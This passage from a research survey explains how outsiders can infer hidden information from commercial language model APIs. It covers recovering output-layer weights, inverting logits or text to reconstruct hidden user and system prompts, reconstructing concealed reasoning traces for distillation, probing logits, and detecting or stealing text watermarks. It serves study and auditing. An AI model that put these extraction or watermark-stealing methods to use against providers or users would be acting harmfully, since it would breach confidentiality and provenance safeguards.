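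The algorithm needs logits rather than samples because it adds and rescales logits, which can turn a difference too small to observe in samples into a large one. For example, suppose one model gives two tokens logits of (40, 0) and another gives them (40, 20). Both models pick the first token almost every time, and a million samples from each would almost certainly look the same. But dividing the logits by 40 gives the second token a probability of 27% in the first model and 38% in the second.

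The algorithm also has to choose which continuations to query, since there are too many to try them all. It starts with a few, builds a trial copy of the model and checks it against the original on random continuations. When the two differ on a continuation, the algorithm adds it to the list and repeats the process. Each difference reveals a direction that the list had missed, and in a space of $d$ dimensions this can happen at most $d$ times at each position in the text, up to logarithmic factors.

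An outsider could build the required oracle from an interface with logprobs and logit bias, using the 25,000 queries per prefix calculated above. The larger difficulty is that the theorem requires the error of the model's best rank-$d$ approximation to shrink like $1/d^C$ for some sufficiently large constant $C$. In the open model OLMo2-1b, Golowich and colleagues measured a decline of roughly $1/d^{0.1}$, which means that halving the error requires multiplying the rank by about a thousand. The guarantee therefore does not cover the models that inspired it, although they regard the assumption as the right kind. When they ran a simplified version of the method on a very small story-writing model, with a rank of 4,000, the copy produced readable but odd sentences, such as "he still soundly looked down the newspaper".

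### Why exact recovery stops at the last layer

An outsider who has recovered $WG$ can solve for the final hidden state behind any prompt, up to the same unknown transformation. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to go further and recover earlier layers, because those layers contain nonlinear functions. The output layer was recoverable because it is linear. Its outputs fill a flat space whatever its inputs are, and an outsider can measure that space without knowing the inputs. The outputs of earlier layers have no such simple shape, and the outsider also can't see or choose the numbers that enter those layers.

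Researchers have extracted every layer of small ReLU networks, an older type whose activation function bends at a single point. The attacks change the input by tiny amounts and look for places where the output bends. Language models take tokens, which can't be changed by tiny amounts. They also use smoother activation functions, along with attention and normalization, which these attacks cannot handle. Language models are far larger as well, and their interfaces return numbers of limited precision.

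Later work has made progress by assuming the attacker has more access. *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks* (2026) recovers weight directions inside one type of transformer block, but the attacker must be able to choose the block's inputs and read its raw outputs, and a commercial interface allows neither. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (2026) proves that queries can recover attention weights in a simplified setting, but states that the analysis has no immediate implications for deployed models. According to *Extraction meets Distillation* (2026), several stages of extraction from deep networks rely on gradients, hidden activations or the true weights of earlier layers, which ordinary queries don't return.

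*From Models to Services*, a November 2026 survey of 25 classes of attack, still cites the 2024 output-layer attack as its example of exact extraction from production models. The other kind of model stealing it describes is training a cheaper model on the outputs, which copies the original's behaviour but does not recover its weights.

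## Inferring hidden prompts, inputs and reasoning

No one has recovered the layers beneath a commercial model's output layer, but the final hidden state they compute depends on everything in the model's context, including system prompts, other people's pictures and the model's own hidden reasoning. Someone with the resulting logits, or enough of the resulting text, can try to infer the input. Unlike the recovery of $W$, this usually produces a guess, which can look complete even where it is wrong.

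### How a distribution reflects unseen text

Suppose a hidden prompt concerns either a dog or a cat, and in both cases the model opens its answer with "Sure" 95% of the time. The token "bark" has a probability of 20 in a million after the dog prompt and 5 in a million after the cat prompt. Someone who sees only sampled words would need about 50,000 draws on average to see "bark" once after the dog prompt, but the token's logprob, which is 1.39 higher after the dog prompt, is enough to tell the two prompts apart. A vocabulary holds tens of thousands of tokens, and each one's logprob can make some prompts a little more likely than others.

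Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Language Model Inversion*, tested how long such differences last. They took 100 passages from Wikipedia, replaced one word in the first sentence of each with a synonym, and compared the next-token distributions further along. The effect of the swap could disappear when measured by KL divergence, because KL divergence gives most of its weight to the most likely tokens. But when they stored the probabilities as 16-bit numbers and compared them bit by bit, differences remained, and much of the information about the original word was in the probabilities of unlikely tokens.

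This is partly because each layer of a transformer adds to the numbers from the layer below instead of replacing them, which Fedzechkina and colleagues note tends to prevent compression. A general-purpose model also has to be able to answer whatever question comes next, so training never teaches it to keep only one set of details.

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that, in exact arithmetic, different prompts almost surely lead to different hidden states. It also reports no collisions in billions of tests on six models. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches an extension of the proof from hidden states to output distributions. Real models round their numbers, so the guarantee doesn't carry over exactly. Even if only one prompt fits, finding it is a separate problem.

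Recovering a hidden prompt can be easy with access to the model's activations. In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) recovered 67% of ten-token prompts exactly from the last-layer states of GPT-2, a small open model, and 97.5% when they searched over more candidate tokens. Outsiders who have only a commercial model's outputs need another method.

### Training an inverter

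An outsider can train a second model, called an inverter, to guess prompts from outputs. The outsider sends the target model many known prompts and records its output for each. The inverter learns from these pairs to write the prompt from the output. The outsider then applies it to an output whose prompt is unknown.

Morris and colleagues built the first inverter that worked from a language model's probabilities. They collected 2.33 million prompts and used the next-token distributions of Llama-2 7B, an open model from Meta. The inverter started from T5, a text-to-text model that takes a sequence of 768-number vectors as input. To fit this format, they split the 32,000 logprobs into 42 pieces, passed each piece through a small network, and fed the results to T5 as if they were a sentence of 42 words.

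On prompts outside its training data, the inverter exactly reproduced 27% for the original Llama-2 model and 23% for the chat version, which was further trained to follow instructions. Many of the other guesses were close. Token F1, which balances the share of guessed tokens that are right against the share of the prompt's tokens that were guessed, was 78% for the original model and 76% for the chat version.

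The inverter's errors tended to be plausible substitutions. From the distribution after a question about the Charles "Chick" Evans Memorial Scholarship, it produced a question about the Charles E. Chen Scholarship Program. It turned a question about John Steinbeck, *Of Mice and Men* and the Nobel Prize into one about J. D. Salinger, *The Catcher in the Rye* and the Pulitzer Prize, with the correct year for Salinger's novel. The raw probabilities had favoured neither title, so the inverter had supplied a plausible one. Because it always returns fluent text, a reader can't tell which words the distribution supports and which the inverter supplied.

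The inverter also did worse on unfamiliar kinds of prompt. For the chat model, exact recovery fell to 8% on coding prompts. Recovery also stayed poor until the inverter had almost all 32,000 values in the distribution. On an interface that offers only logit bias and the top token, collecting those values by binary search would take 17 queries per token, or about 540,000 queries for one hidden prompt.

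### Using several steps of the answer

A method called PILS, described in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, reduces this cost. Because of the softmax bottleneck, the logprobs of the whole vocabulary hold no more information than the final hidden state $h$, which has $d$ entries. PILS therefore needs the logprobs of only $d$ tokens and one reference token $r$, and it works with the differences:

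$$\log p_i - \log p_r = (w_i - w_r)\cdot h,$$

where $w_i$ is the row of the output layer for token $i$. The $d$ differences together are a linear transformation of $h$. If the rows $w_i - w_r$ are linearly independent, the differences preserve everything in $h$. In practice some rows are nearly dependent, so the researchers used 100 extra tokens. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, they estimated that one step would take about 4,600 logprobs instead of 100,277.

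The saving makes it practical to use many positions in the answer. With one position, PILS recovered 24% of prompts to Llama 2 Chat exactly, about the same as the 2023 inverter with the full distribution. With 64 positions, it recovered 51%. On coding prompts, a kind absent from its training data, PILS recovered 60%, compared with 17% for the best earlier method, which used only text, and 8% for the 2023 inverter, which used probabilities from one position.

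Later positions help because a model tends to echo different parts of its prompt as it writes. In one example, the hidden word "afraid" became recoverable when the model wrote "fear". The link is sometimes less obvious. The hidden word "felt" became recoverable when the model wrote "have".

System prompts were much harder to recover, which the researchers think is likely because chat models' training discourages revealing them. On two collections of system prompts, PILS reached a token F1 of 38% and 34%, which rose to 51% and 44% after further training on 50 examples from each collection. Inverters also don't transfer well between models. One trained on Llama 2's logprobs scored only 38% on ordinary prompts to Mistral 7B, while an inverter that used text scored 61%.

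### Inverting text alone

Text gives an inverter much less information. When Morris and colleagues trained one on single answers from Llama-2 Chat, it recovered no prompts exactly, but it often got the subject and many of the words, with a token F1 of 65%.

One remedy is to collect more answers. The 2024 method output2prompt uses about 64 answers per hidden prompt, according to *PTP* (Suhail, Naidu and colleagues, 2026). *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* (Ye, Hu and colleagues, 2025) used only one answer for each user prompt and eight answers to different questions for each system prompt. In its tests, output2prompt recovered 4% of user prompts and none of the system prompts exactly, though its token F1 on system prompts was 50%. The paper's own inverter matched the original phrasing somewhat better, but it needs the target model's weights.

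Suhail and colleagues instead inferred the prompt from a single answer. They trained a language model to write backwards, predicting each token from the tokens that follow it. For training text, they had the target model generate one passage starting from each token in its vocabulary, with a new set of passages for each pass through the data. They then trained the backwards model further on 400 real prompts and their answers. Given a new answer, it reads from the last token to the first, then keeps predicting earlier tokens to produce a guess at the prompt.

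This inverter exactly recovered 65% of 100 test prompts when the target was the chat version of Qwen3-0.6B, a very small open model. It recovered 17% for Llama-2 7B Chat, which splits text into tokens differently from the inverter. The inverter needs only one answer to recover a prompt, but collecting its training text takes tens of thousands of queries or more.

| Method | Needed for each hidden prompt | Exact recovery, Llama-2 7B Chat |
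|---|---|---|
| 2023 inverter | All 32,000 logprobs at one position | 23% |
| PILS | About 4,200 logprobs at each of up to 64 positions | 51% |
| output2prompt | About 64 text answers | 21% |
| PTP | One text answer | 17% |

The first three figures come from the same collection of prompts. The last comes from a different one, so it is only roughly comparable.

An outsider can check a recovered prompt by running it and comparing the new answers with the originals. Suhail and colleagues sent their guesses back to the small Qwen model, and 62% of the new answers matched the originals exactly. A match doesn't prove that the wording is right, because different prompts can lead to the same answer. A prompt that produces the same answers may be good enough for an auditor who wants to know how a system prompt changes a model's behaviour, but the auditor has tested it only on the questions asked.

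### Reading a picture from a one-word answer

An outsider may want to know only one fact about the input. The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier that learns to predict one property from a model's internal numbers or its outputs. In the yes-or-no picture experiment described earlier, Fedzechkina and colleagues at Apple mainly used linear probes, which base each prediction on weighted sums of those numbers.

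The researchers used 2,400 computer-drawn scenes, each with three to ten cubes, spheres and cylinders, and a standard set of photographs. They added noise or blur to some copies and gave the pictures to Qwen3-VL-8B, LLaVA-7B and Llama-3.2-11B. They trained a separate probe for each layer's activations and for each set of logits, and kept all versions of each test picture out of the training data.

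The table shows the share of colours that the probes identified correctly, adding the other two models to the Qwen results given earlier. The models have 33 to 41 layers, and the researchers set the number of logits in proportion to the number of layers.

| What the probe received | Qwen3-VL-8B | LLaVA-7B | Llama-3.2-11B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (guessing) | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Two logits, "yes" and "no" | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
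| One logit per layer | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| Two logits per layer | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| Best hidden state | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Only the 20 largest logits visible | 0.37–0.48 | 0.48–0.56 | 0.30–0.36 |

The other two models follow the same pattern as Qwen, although Llama needs more logits. In the paper's table, the two logits predict the type of noise in a picture with 37% accuracy for Qwen, where guessing gives 33%, and about 50% for the other two models. The paper's text nevertheless describes the noise as predictable from these logits with high accuracy.

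Because some questions named the colour, the photographs provided a cleaner test. Here, a probe predicted whether a picture included a person when the question was about something else. Its accuracy was 50% with Qwen's two logits, no better than guessing. Accuracy was 73% with two logits per layer, 92% with thirteen per layer (several hundred in all), and 94% with the best hidden state.

With only the 20 largest logits visible for each answer, the same test gave 52% to 58%. The researchers set every missing logit to the smallest visible one, the highest value a missing logit could have. Guesses at the number of other objects in a scene also got worse. They were off by an average of 0.84 with 15 logits per layer, 1.55 with 20 visible logits, and 2.0 without any logits.

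Training a probe to infer a property of a picture takes few queries, all using pictures whose contents the outsider already knows. On the two properties tested, probes beat guessing after about 100 training queries, even with only 20 visible logits, and their accuracy began to level off near 5,000 queries. A trained probe needs the logits from only one reply to guess the property of an unknown picture.

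### Decodable and used

These results don't show that the models used colour to decide between yes and no. A property is decodable if someone can predict it from a model's activations or outputs. The model uses the property if changing it would change the answer. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) illustrates the difference with a model that chooses between two answers. The first answer always has a logit of 0, and the second has a logit of −2 or −1, depending on a hidden bit. At temperature zero, the model always gives the first answer, so the bit has no effect on the text, but anyone who sees the second logit can tell what the bit is.

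At temperature 1, the bit does affect the text. The second answer appears 12% of the time for one value of the bit and 27% for the other, so a user could work out the bit by sampling repeatedly. Whether a model uses a property can therefore depend on how the provider samples the model's answers.

Information about an input can be lost but not gained from the final hidden state to the logits to the chosen token. A wrong answer therefore doesn't show that the model lacked the information to get it right. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) examined cases where a model had picked the wrong candidate from a list. A probe on the final layer identified the correct candidate 74% of the time, compared with about 2% by chance.

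Probes can also mislead. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, points out that a probe may pick up something that only correlates with the property it is meant to detect. For instance, a probe for parts of speech might be detecting how common each word is.

To find out what a model uses, researchers have to change something and see whether the answer changes. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) did this with an image model that counts objects, copying activations from one picture's run into another's. In the last layers, probes could recover the count from the activations at an object's position with more than 90% accuracy, yet replacing those activations left the model's answer unchanged. In the middle layers, probes at the same positions were much less accurate, but replacing the activations could change the answer.

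*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) found a similar mismatch in a language model. The researchers told Gemma-2-9B to answer true-or-false questions wrongly and studied a probe for truthfulness. They split the model's activations into 16,384 features and removed small groups of them. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model changed between 13% and 27% of the answers, depending on how many they removed. Removing features that mattered mainly to the probe changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%. The contrast was weaker when they chose the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half. Removing the shared features then changed 12% of the answers, and removing the features that mattered mainly to the probe changed 8.5%.

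If an auditor can predict an applicant's sex from the logits behind a hiring recommendation, the logits leak private information. This does not show that the model discriminates, because sex may affect only the logits of tokens unrelated to the recommendation. To test for discrimination, the auditor can change only the applicant's sex in the input and compare how often the model recommends hiring. The auditor can do this without logits by sampling enough answers to estimate both rates.

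### Reconstructing hidden reasoning

Commercial interfaces that hide a model's reasoning still return its answer and sometimes a summary of the reasoning. In *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026) trained an inverter to write a full reasoning trace from these outputs.

The researchers used an open model that shows its reasoning as a surrogate, and began with its traces for 10,000 questions. Another model condensed each trace into a summary in the style of those that commercial models show. The researchers trained the inverter to reconstruct the full trace from the question, summary and answer. They then applied it to the target model's summaries and answers for different questions, and trained a student model on the resulting synthetic traces. They also trained a version of the inverter that needs no summaries.

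To compare synthetic traces with real ones, the researchers used DeepSeek-R1 as the target because its traces are public. With a much weaker surrogate, the synthetic traces had a token F1 of 53% with summaries and 49% without. Token F1 ignores word order, and any two solutions to the same problem share numbers, symbols and stock phrases, so these scores don't mean that half of the reasoning was recovered. A model with no training in the task scored 35% to 38%, even though it wrote only about 1,000 tokens per trace and R1 averaged 6,131. For pairs of adjacent words, the inverter's traces overlapped the real ones by 30% with summaries and 22% without.

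They cared more about whether the traces made good training material. The next table gives the scores of one student, Qwen2.5-7B, when the target was OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, which hides its reasoning. MATH500 contains competition mathematics problems, and JEEBench covers physics, chemistry and mathematics.

| What the student trained on | MATH500 | JEEBench |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 71.2% | 28.3% |
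| GPT-5.4 mini's answers | 68.4% | 27.6% |
| GPT-5.4 mini's answers and summaries | 19.8% | 1.6% |
| A weak surrogate's own traces | 63.2% | 19.7% |
| Synthetic traces, using the weak surrogate | 73.2% | 31.6% |
| R1's own traces | 72.2% | 43.7% |
| Synthetic traces, using R1 as surrogate | 76.0% | 43.7% |

The size of the gain depends on the comparison. With the weak surrogate, training on synthetic traces gave a JEEBench score 12 points higher than training on the surrogate's own traces, but only 3 points higher than no further training. With R1 as surrogate, synthetic traces did no better than R1's public traces on JEEBench, though they added 4 points on MATH500. Neither kind of synthetic trace improved the student's score on a set of coding problems. Zhang and colleagues expect inversion to help most when the target is much stronger than any model whose reasoning the attacker can see.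 They spent 173 dollars collecting 10,000 answers and summaries from GPT-5.4 mini.

A reconstructed trace can be good training material even if it misrepresents the model's actual reasoning. In one test, R1 was both surrogate and target, and the inverter received no summaries. A student trained on the synthetic traces scored 74.1% on MATH500, while one trained on R1's real traces scored 72.2%. The researchers think this is because real traces include backtracking and dead ends, whereas the inverter starts from the final answer and writes a clean path to it. The synthetic traces can therefore lack dead ends that an auditor studying R1's reasoning would want to see.

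For GPT-5.4 mini, Zhang and colleagues say they can't tell whether the synthetic traces match the real reasoning. A model might solve a problem by calculation on one occasion and by recalling a leaked answer key on another, and give the same answer both times. Without a summary, the inverter receives the same input in both cases, so it can't distinguish them. It will probably write a calculation both times, because the surrogate's traces contained calculations. Drawing more traces from the inverter would not help. A summary might reveal the difference, but only if it mentions the answer key.

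A reconstructed trace, however plausible, is therefore not evidence of what the model actually thought. The real traces would be better evidence, and *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues, 2026) reports that outsiders could directly expose encrypted traces from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

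## Testing whether a model's text carries a hidden watermark

A reconstructed prompt or reasoning trace is hard to check while the provider keeps the original secret. Watermarks avoid this problem, because researchers can put the hidden rule into an open model themselves and then see whether an outsider's test finds it. A watermark is a pattern that a provider deliberately adds to a model's text with a secret key, so that anyone who has the key can recognise the text later. (Models also have natural habits of wording, but nobody chose those and no key goes with them.)

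Google DeepMind has watermarked text from its Gemini models since 2024, according to Every's *How Claude’s Text Watermarks Work*. In *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, Anthropic promises machine-readable marking in Claude models launched in the EU from 2 August 2026, and Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) reports that the marking will apply wherever Claude is offered. A watermark in plain text has to influence which words the model writes, so a large enough sample might reveal it to someone without the key, depending on how the watermark uses the key.

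### Red-green watermarks

The best-known design, which John Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023, favours a different set of tokens at each step. Before drawing a token, the program combines the secret key with the last few tokens and uses the result to split the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens. It then adds a fixed bias $\delta$ to the logit of every green token and draws as usual. Han and Hashimoto (2026), in *Reconciling Privacy with Provenance for Language Model Watermarks*, write the new probability of a token $y$ as

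$$\frac{p(y)\,e^{\delta g(y)}}{\sum_{y'} p(y')\,e^{\delta g(y')}},$$

where $p$ is the original probability and $g$ is 1 for green tokens and 0 for red ones.

Suppose "grey" and "overcast" are the only possible next words, each with a probability of 50%. If only "overcast" is green and the bias is 2, its probability rises to $e^2/(e^2+1)$, or about 88%. A different preceding word gives a different split into green and red words, which may favour "grey" instead. If both words are the same colour, their probabilities stay at 50%.

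The bias has less effect when one word is much more likely than the others, so predictable text carries a weaker watermark. For example, if a green word has a probability of 1% and a red word has 99%, the bias raises the green word's probability only to 7%. Android Authority reports that Claude's watermark is likewise weaker in factual passages and harder to detect in short ones.

Someone with the key can recompute the split at every position and count the green tokens. If a fraction $\gamma$ of the vocabulary is green, an ordinary text of $L$ tokens should contain about $\gamma L$ of them. The detector measures the excess in standard errors:

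$$z = \frac{n_{\text{green}} - \gamma L}{\sqrt{L\gamma(1-\gamma)}}.$$

If half the vocabulary is green, a 200-token text with 130 green tokens has $z = 4.2$. Unwatermarked text would score that high about once in 90,000 times.

An outsider can't count green tokens, and overall word frequencies don't help much. With half the vocabulary green, "overcast" is green and "grey" isn't after about a quarter of preceding words, and the reverse is true after another quarter. Over many preceding words, the 88% and 12% rates average out, so each word still appears about half the time. The outsider has to compare the same choice after different preceding words.

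Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2024) built a test on this idea in *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks*. The test requires only access to the model's text, without control over the temperature. They asked a model to complete a sentence with a random word from a list of four fruits. The sentence began with a phrase such as "I bought", followed by one digit repeated several times. They used ten opening phrases and nine digits, and collected 100 answers for each of the 90 combinations.

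An ordinary model may prefer one fruit to another, but the digit should not affect that preference much. In a red-green scheme, the repeated digit fills the stretch of text that determines the split, so one digit can make a fruit more common after every opening phrase and another can make it less common. An effect as large as the one in the example is easy to detect with 100 answers, because a jump from 50% to 88% is more than seven standard errors.

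To measure this, the researchers arranged the estimated frequencies in a grid, with a row for each phrase and a column for each digit, and flagged the unusually high and low cells. They counted the flags of the same kind in each column and took the difference between the largest and smallest counts. Then they shuffled the cells 10,000 times and estimated the share of shuffles that produced a difference at least as large. They used the upper end of a 99% confidence interval for that share as the p-value, to allow for the limited number of shuffles.

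### Fixed-key sampling

Another family of watermarks keeps the model's probabilities but changes the random numbers used to choose tokens. To draw a token, a program can lay the tokens end to end along a line from 0 to 1, giving each a length equal to its probability. It then picks a random number and writes the token at that point. Rohith Kuditipudi and colleagues developed fixed-key sampling, which takes the random numbers from a secret list. For each answer, the program starts at a random place in the list, takes one entry per token and returns to the top if it reaches the end. In one version, the entries also determine the order of the tokens along the line.

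A single answer shorter than the list shows nothing unusual, because the provider chose the entries at random and each token therefore appears with its original probability. But a list of 256 entries has only 256 starting places. With the same prompt and settings, the program writes the same answer whenever it starts at the same place, so it can produce at most 256 different answers, however many requests are sent.

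If the list has $m$ entries, Gloaguen and colleagues calculate that $n$ answers to one prompt will on average include

$$m\left(1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{m}\right)^n\right)$$

different ones. With 256 entries, 1,000 requests should give about 251 different answers, and with 2,048 entries about 791. Repeats begin to appear long before the list runs out. Even with 2,048 entries, an outsider is more likely than not to see one within 54 answers.

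The tester requests 1,000 answers of 50 tokens each to the prompt "This is the story of" and compares the growth in the number of different answers with a steady rate of one new answer per request. This comparison is valid only if an unwatermarked model would almost never repeat itself. Gloaguen and colleagues checked this on several models and found that repeats became exponentially rarer as answers grew longer. The tester can therefore use longer answers for a model whose stories are very similar.

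### Watermarks that keep track of used contexts

The designs that Gloaguen and colleagues call cache-augmented change the probabilities, but the changes average out over all possible keys. One of them, $\gamma$-reweight, puts the tokens in an order that depends on the key and the preceding few tokens. It then removes the first half of the total probability and doubles what is left.

For example, a model might choose apples with 60% probability and pears with 40%. If apples come first, they lose 50 of their 60 points, and doubling the remaining 10 leaves them at 20%. If pears come first, they lose all 40 points and apples lose 10, so doubling the remaining 50 puts apples at 100%. The two orders are equally likely, so the average probability of apples is still 60%.

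If the same context came up again, however, the order would be the same, and an outsider who repeated the question would see 20% or 100% every time. To prevent this, the program keeps a cache of the contexts it has already used. When a context recurs, the program draws from the original probabilities.

The cache creates a different trace, because the answers depend on whether a context is new. Gloaguen and colleagues' test asks the model to write a random string and then pick one of two fruits. The string makes it unlikely that another user has already put the same context in the cache. The test collects 75 answers while the context is in the cache and 75 more with the cache cleared before each one. Fisher's exact test, a standard comparison of two proportions, checks whether the share of answers naming each fruit differs between the two sets. In the example, the shares would differ by 40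 percentage points.

This test relies on guesses about the provider's system. If all customers share a cache, the tester has to wait for it to clear. If it clears less often than expected, both sets of answers come from the original probabilities and the test misses the watermark. Leaving out the cache would not hide the watermark. When Gloaguen and colleagues tried these schemes without a cache, their red-green test detected them on all three models.

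### Results on open models

The researchers ran all three tests on seven open models with and without watermarks, repeating each experiment 100 times. Each setting in the table is one model with one version of a watermark. The costs are based on OpenAI's prices for GPT-4o in November 2024.

| Watermark family | Answers used per test | Cost (US dollars) | Settings with a median p-value below 0.05 |
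|---|---|---|---|
| Red-green | 9,000 | Under 3 | 54 of 56 |
| Fixed-key sampling | 1,000 | 0.28 | 14 of 14 |
| Cache-augmented | 150 | 0.10 | 21 of 21 |

Both failures of the red-green test were on Qwen2-7B. No test had a median p-value below 0.05 on an unwatermarked model or on a model with a watermark from another family.

Medians don't show how often a single run gives the wrong result. On Llama 2 13B, a single run of the cache test at the 5% level detected the weakest version of the watermark it targets only 56% of the time. On unwatermarked models, the red-green test's false positive rate never exceeded the intended 5%, but each of the other two tests reached 10% for one model. Running all three tests also raises the chance of a false positive, so a single p-value just under 0.05 is weak evidence of a watermark.

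Gloaguen and colleagues also tried to hide the watermarks from their own tests. Turning the watermark off for every second answer did little to hide the red-green and fixed-key schemes, although it raised the median p-value for one cache-augmented scheme to 0.058. Switching fixed-key sampling off for a random 5% of tokens worked better, raising the p-value to 0.65 when the list had 2,048 entries. Only about 8% of 50-token answers then follow the list from start to finish, so exact repeats become rare. The researchers note that collecting more answers could offset some of this effect.

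### Tests of deployed models

In 2024, the researchers ran the same tests on three commercial models and got these p-values:

| Test | GPT-4 | Claude 3 | Gemini 1.0 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-green | 0.998 | 0.638 | 0.683 |
| Fixed-key sampling | 0.938 | 0.844 | 0.938 |
| Cache-augmented | 0.510 | 0.135 | 0.478 |

None of these results is evidence of a watermark. The tests had worked on open models, so the results are evidence against the schemes the tests target, at least at strengths like those in the experiments. They don't rule out other kinds of watermark.

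Google DeepMind released SynthID-Text, the watermark it uses for Gemini, after Gloaguen and colleagues had finished the first version of their paper. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *MarkSec* that the program draws candidate tokens, scores them with a key-dependent function, and compares them in pairs until one remains. This looks quite different from adding a bias to green tokens, but both methods make the favoured word depend on the key and the preceding text. Gloaguen and colleagues' red-green test detected SynthID-Text in the open model Gemma-7B, with a median p-value that rounded to zero over 100 runs.

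For SynthID-Text, the run of repeated digits had to be exactly as long as the watermark's context, but for the other red-green schemes it could be longer. The tester therefore has to know or estimate how many preceding tokens the watermark uses. The researchers found no sign of SynthID-Text in the API version of Gemini 1.5 Flash, which was consistent with Google DeepMind's statements about where it used the watermark. They did not test the web version because they would have had to collect thousands of answers by hand.

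Claude's watermark is also based on SynthID-Text, according to Android Authority, but Every notes that Anthropic has not published the settings it uses, so an outsider would first have to estimate the context length. Models that reason before they answer may also be harder to test, because if a model has already chosen a fruit in its hidden reasoning, the watermark can have little effect on the visible answer.

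### Checking a text without the key

After a provider announces that its model watermarks text, a court or publisher may still want to know whether a particular text carries the watermark. Checking normally requires the watermark's key. Anthropic plans to offer a detection API, according to iClarified's *Anthropic Is Now Watermarking Claude's AI Text, Here's How It Works* (2026), but anyone using it would have to trust Anthropic's answer. If Anthropic published the key instead, others could use it to forge or remove the watermark.

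*Rethinking LLM Watermark Detection in Black-Box Settings* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way for an independent auditor to check a text for a watermark without the key. The provider gives the auditor an API with a switch that turns the watermark on and off. The auditor collects answers to the same prompts with the watermark on and with it off, then trains a small model to tell the two sets apart. This model turns any text into a list of numbers that emphasises the differences due to the watermark.

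To judge a disputed text, the auditor compares it with both sets of answers. One score counts how many of its closest neighbours carry the watermark. Others measure its distance from each set as a whole, or compare how predictable its words are. The method combines these scores and uses a large collection of unwatermarked texts to set the alarm threshold, so that false positives stay below a chosen rate. Wang and colleagues report that it works across a range of watermark designs and still works when someone has altered the text.

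The method needs no secret information, but it needs the provider's cooperation. An outsider who can collect only watermarked answers has no unwatermarked ones to compare them with. The auditor also has to trust that the switch removes the watermark, and that the provider uses the same watermark for the auditor as for everyone else.

Han and Hashimoto check texts differently, partly in response to users who saw Claude's watermark as surveillance. Their watermark marks whole answers as green or red and favours green ones only slightly. At one of their settings, the watermark changes the probability of any text by at most a factor of 2.7, so even the key's holder learns little from one text. But from 2,000 short texts, the holder could estimate the share that came from the watermarked model, usually to within about 7 percentage points.

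### Detecting a rule and learning it

A positive red-green test shows that the preceding words affect the model's choices in a way that suggests a watermark, but it doesn't show which tokens are green. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, even a watermark that uses only one preceding token can have 32,000 red-green splits of the vocabulary, one for each possible preceding token. Detecting the watermark requires evidence of at least a few of these splits.

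Some general facts about the rule are fairly easy to find. Gloaguen and colleagues estimated the size of the red-green bias from answers they had already collected. They estimated the context length with about 5,000 more queries. For fixed-key sampling, they estimated the length of the secret list from the rate of repeats. Their estimates ranged from 256 to 259 for lists of 256 entries, and from 1,831 to 2,107 for lists of 2,048.

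Jovanović, Staab and Vechev (2024), in *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models*, went further and learned an approximation of the watermark's rule. Their method assumes that the outsider knows which scheme the provider uses, but not the key. It uses a large number of answers to estimate which tokens the watermark favours in which contexts. The answers cost less than 50 dollars at January 2024 prices.

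The researchers tested their estimated rule by using it to generate new text with a different model. A detector with the real key classified more than 80% of that text as watermarked, so they had learned much of the rule's behaviour without recovering the key, even though their estimates covered only some of the possible contexts. A watermark that uses more preceding tokens has more splits, so it is generally harder to learn.

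An outsider usually has to learn something about a watermark's rule to imitate it, but may not need to in order to remove it. Li and colleagues found that methods that used a learned rule to remove one kind of red-green watermark often did worse than ordinary rewriting when the quality of the resulting text was also considered.

### Unbiased in one answer, visible in many

Researchers call a watermark distortion-free if it leaves the distribution of a single answer unchanged. *SoK* (Zhao, Gunn and colleagues, 2024) defines this to mean that an observer who receives one answer can't tell whether it carries the watermark, even if they can query the original model as often as they like. Fixed-key sampling meets this standard for answers shorter than the list.

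Han and Hashimoto point out that the guarantee holds on average over all the keys the provider might have chosen. But a provider that uses one key for many answers has made only one choice. For example, a model might be supposed to say "heads" or "tails" with equal probability, but have a key that permanently fixes the answer. To someone who doesn't know the key, the first answer looks like a fair coin flip. After 20 identical answers the pattern is obvious, because a fair coin would produce it in only about one in 520,000 series of 20 flips.

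Zhao and colleagues give the example of an image watermark that makes a model draw only dogs. Each picture may be excellent, so a judge can notice the fault only by looking at many pictures.

In *Watermarks for Language Models via Probabilistic Automata*, Wang and Shang (2025) conclude that someone who can make many queries can detect several well-known schemes, including the red-green design and fixed-key sampling. They also built a more varied version of fixed-key sampling, in which the program randomly moves forward one or two places in the secret list after each token. For a 50-token answer, this multiplies the number of possible routes through the list by about $10^{15}$.

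Someone who counted repeated answers would probably miss this watermark. Another statistic might reveal it, and Wang and Shang don't claim that this version is undetectable. A designer who wants to rule out every practical test needs a stronger guarantee.

### Watermarks that no efficient test can find

In cryptography, a watermark is undetectable if no efficient program without the key can tell the watermarked model from the original. The program may send any prompts it likes and choose each one after seeing the earlier answers. Zhao and colleagues express this as

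$$\left|\Pr[D^{M,M} \to 1] - \Pr_k[D^{M,M_k} \to 1]\right| \le \text{negl}(\lambda).$$

Here $D$ is the program, $M$ is the original model and $M_k$ is the model watermarked with the key $k$. The program has access either to two copies of the original or to the original and the watermarked model, and an output of 1 means "watermarked". The security parameter $\lambda$ sets the length of the key. The right-hand side shrinks faster than one divided by any polynomial in $\lambda$, so a somewhat longer key makes the program's advantage very small.

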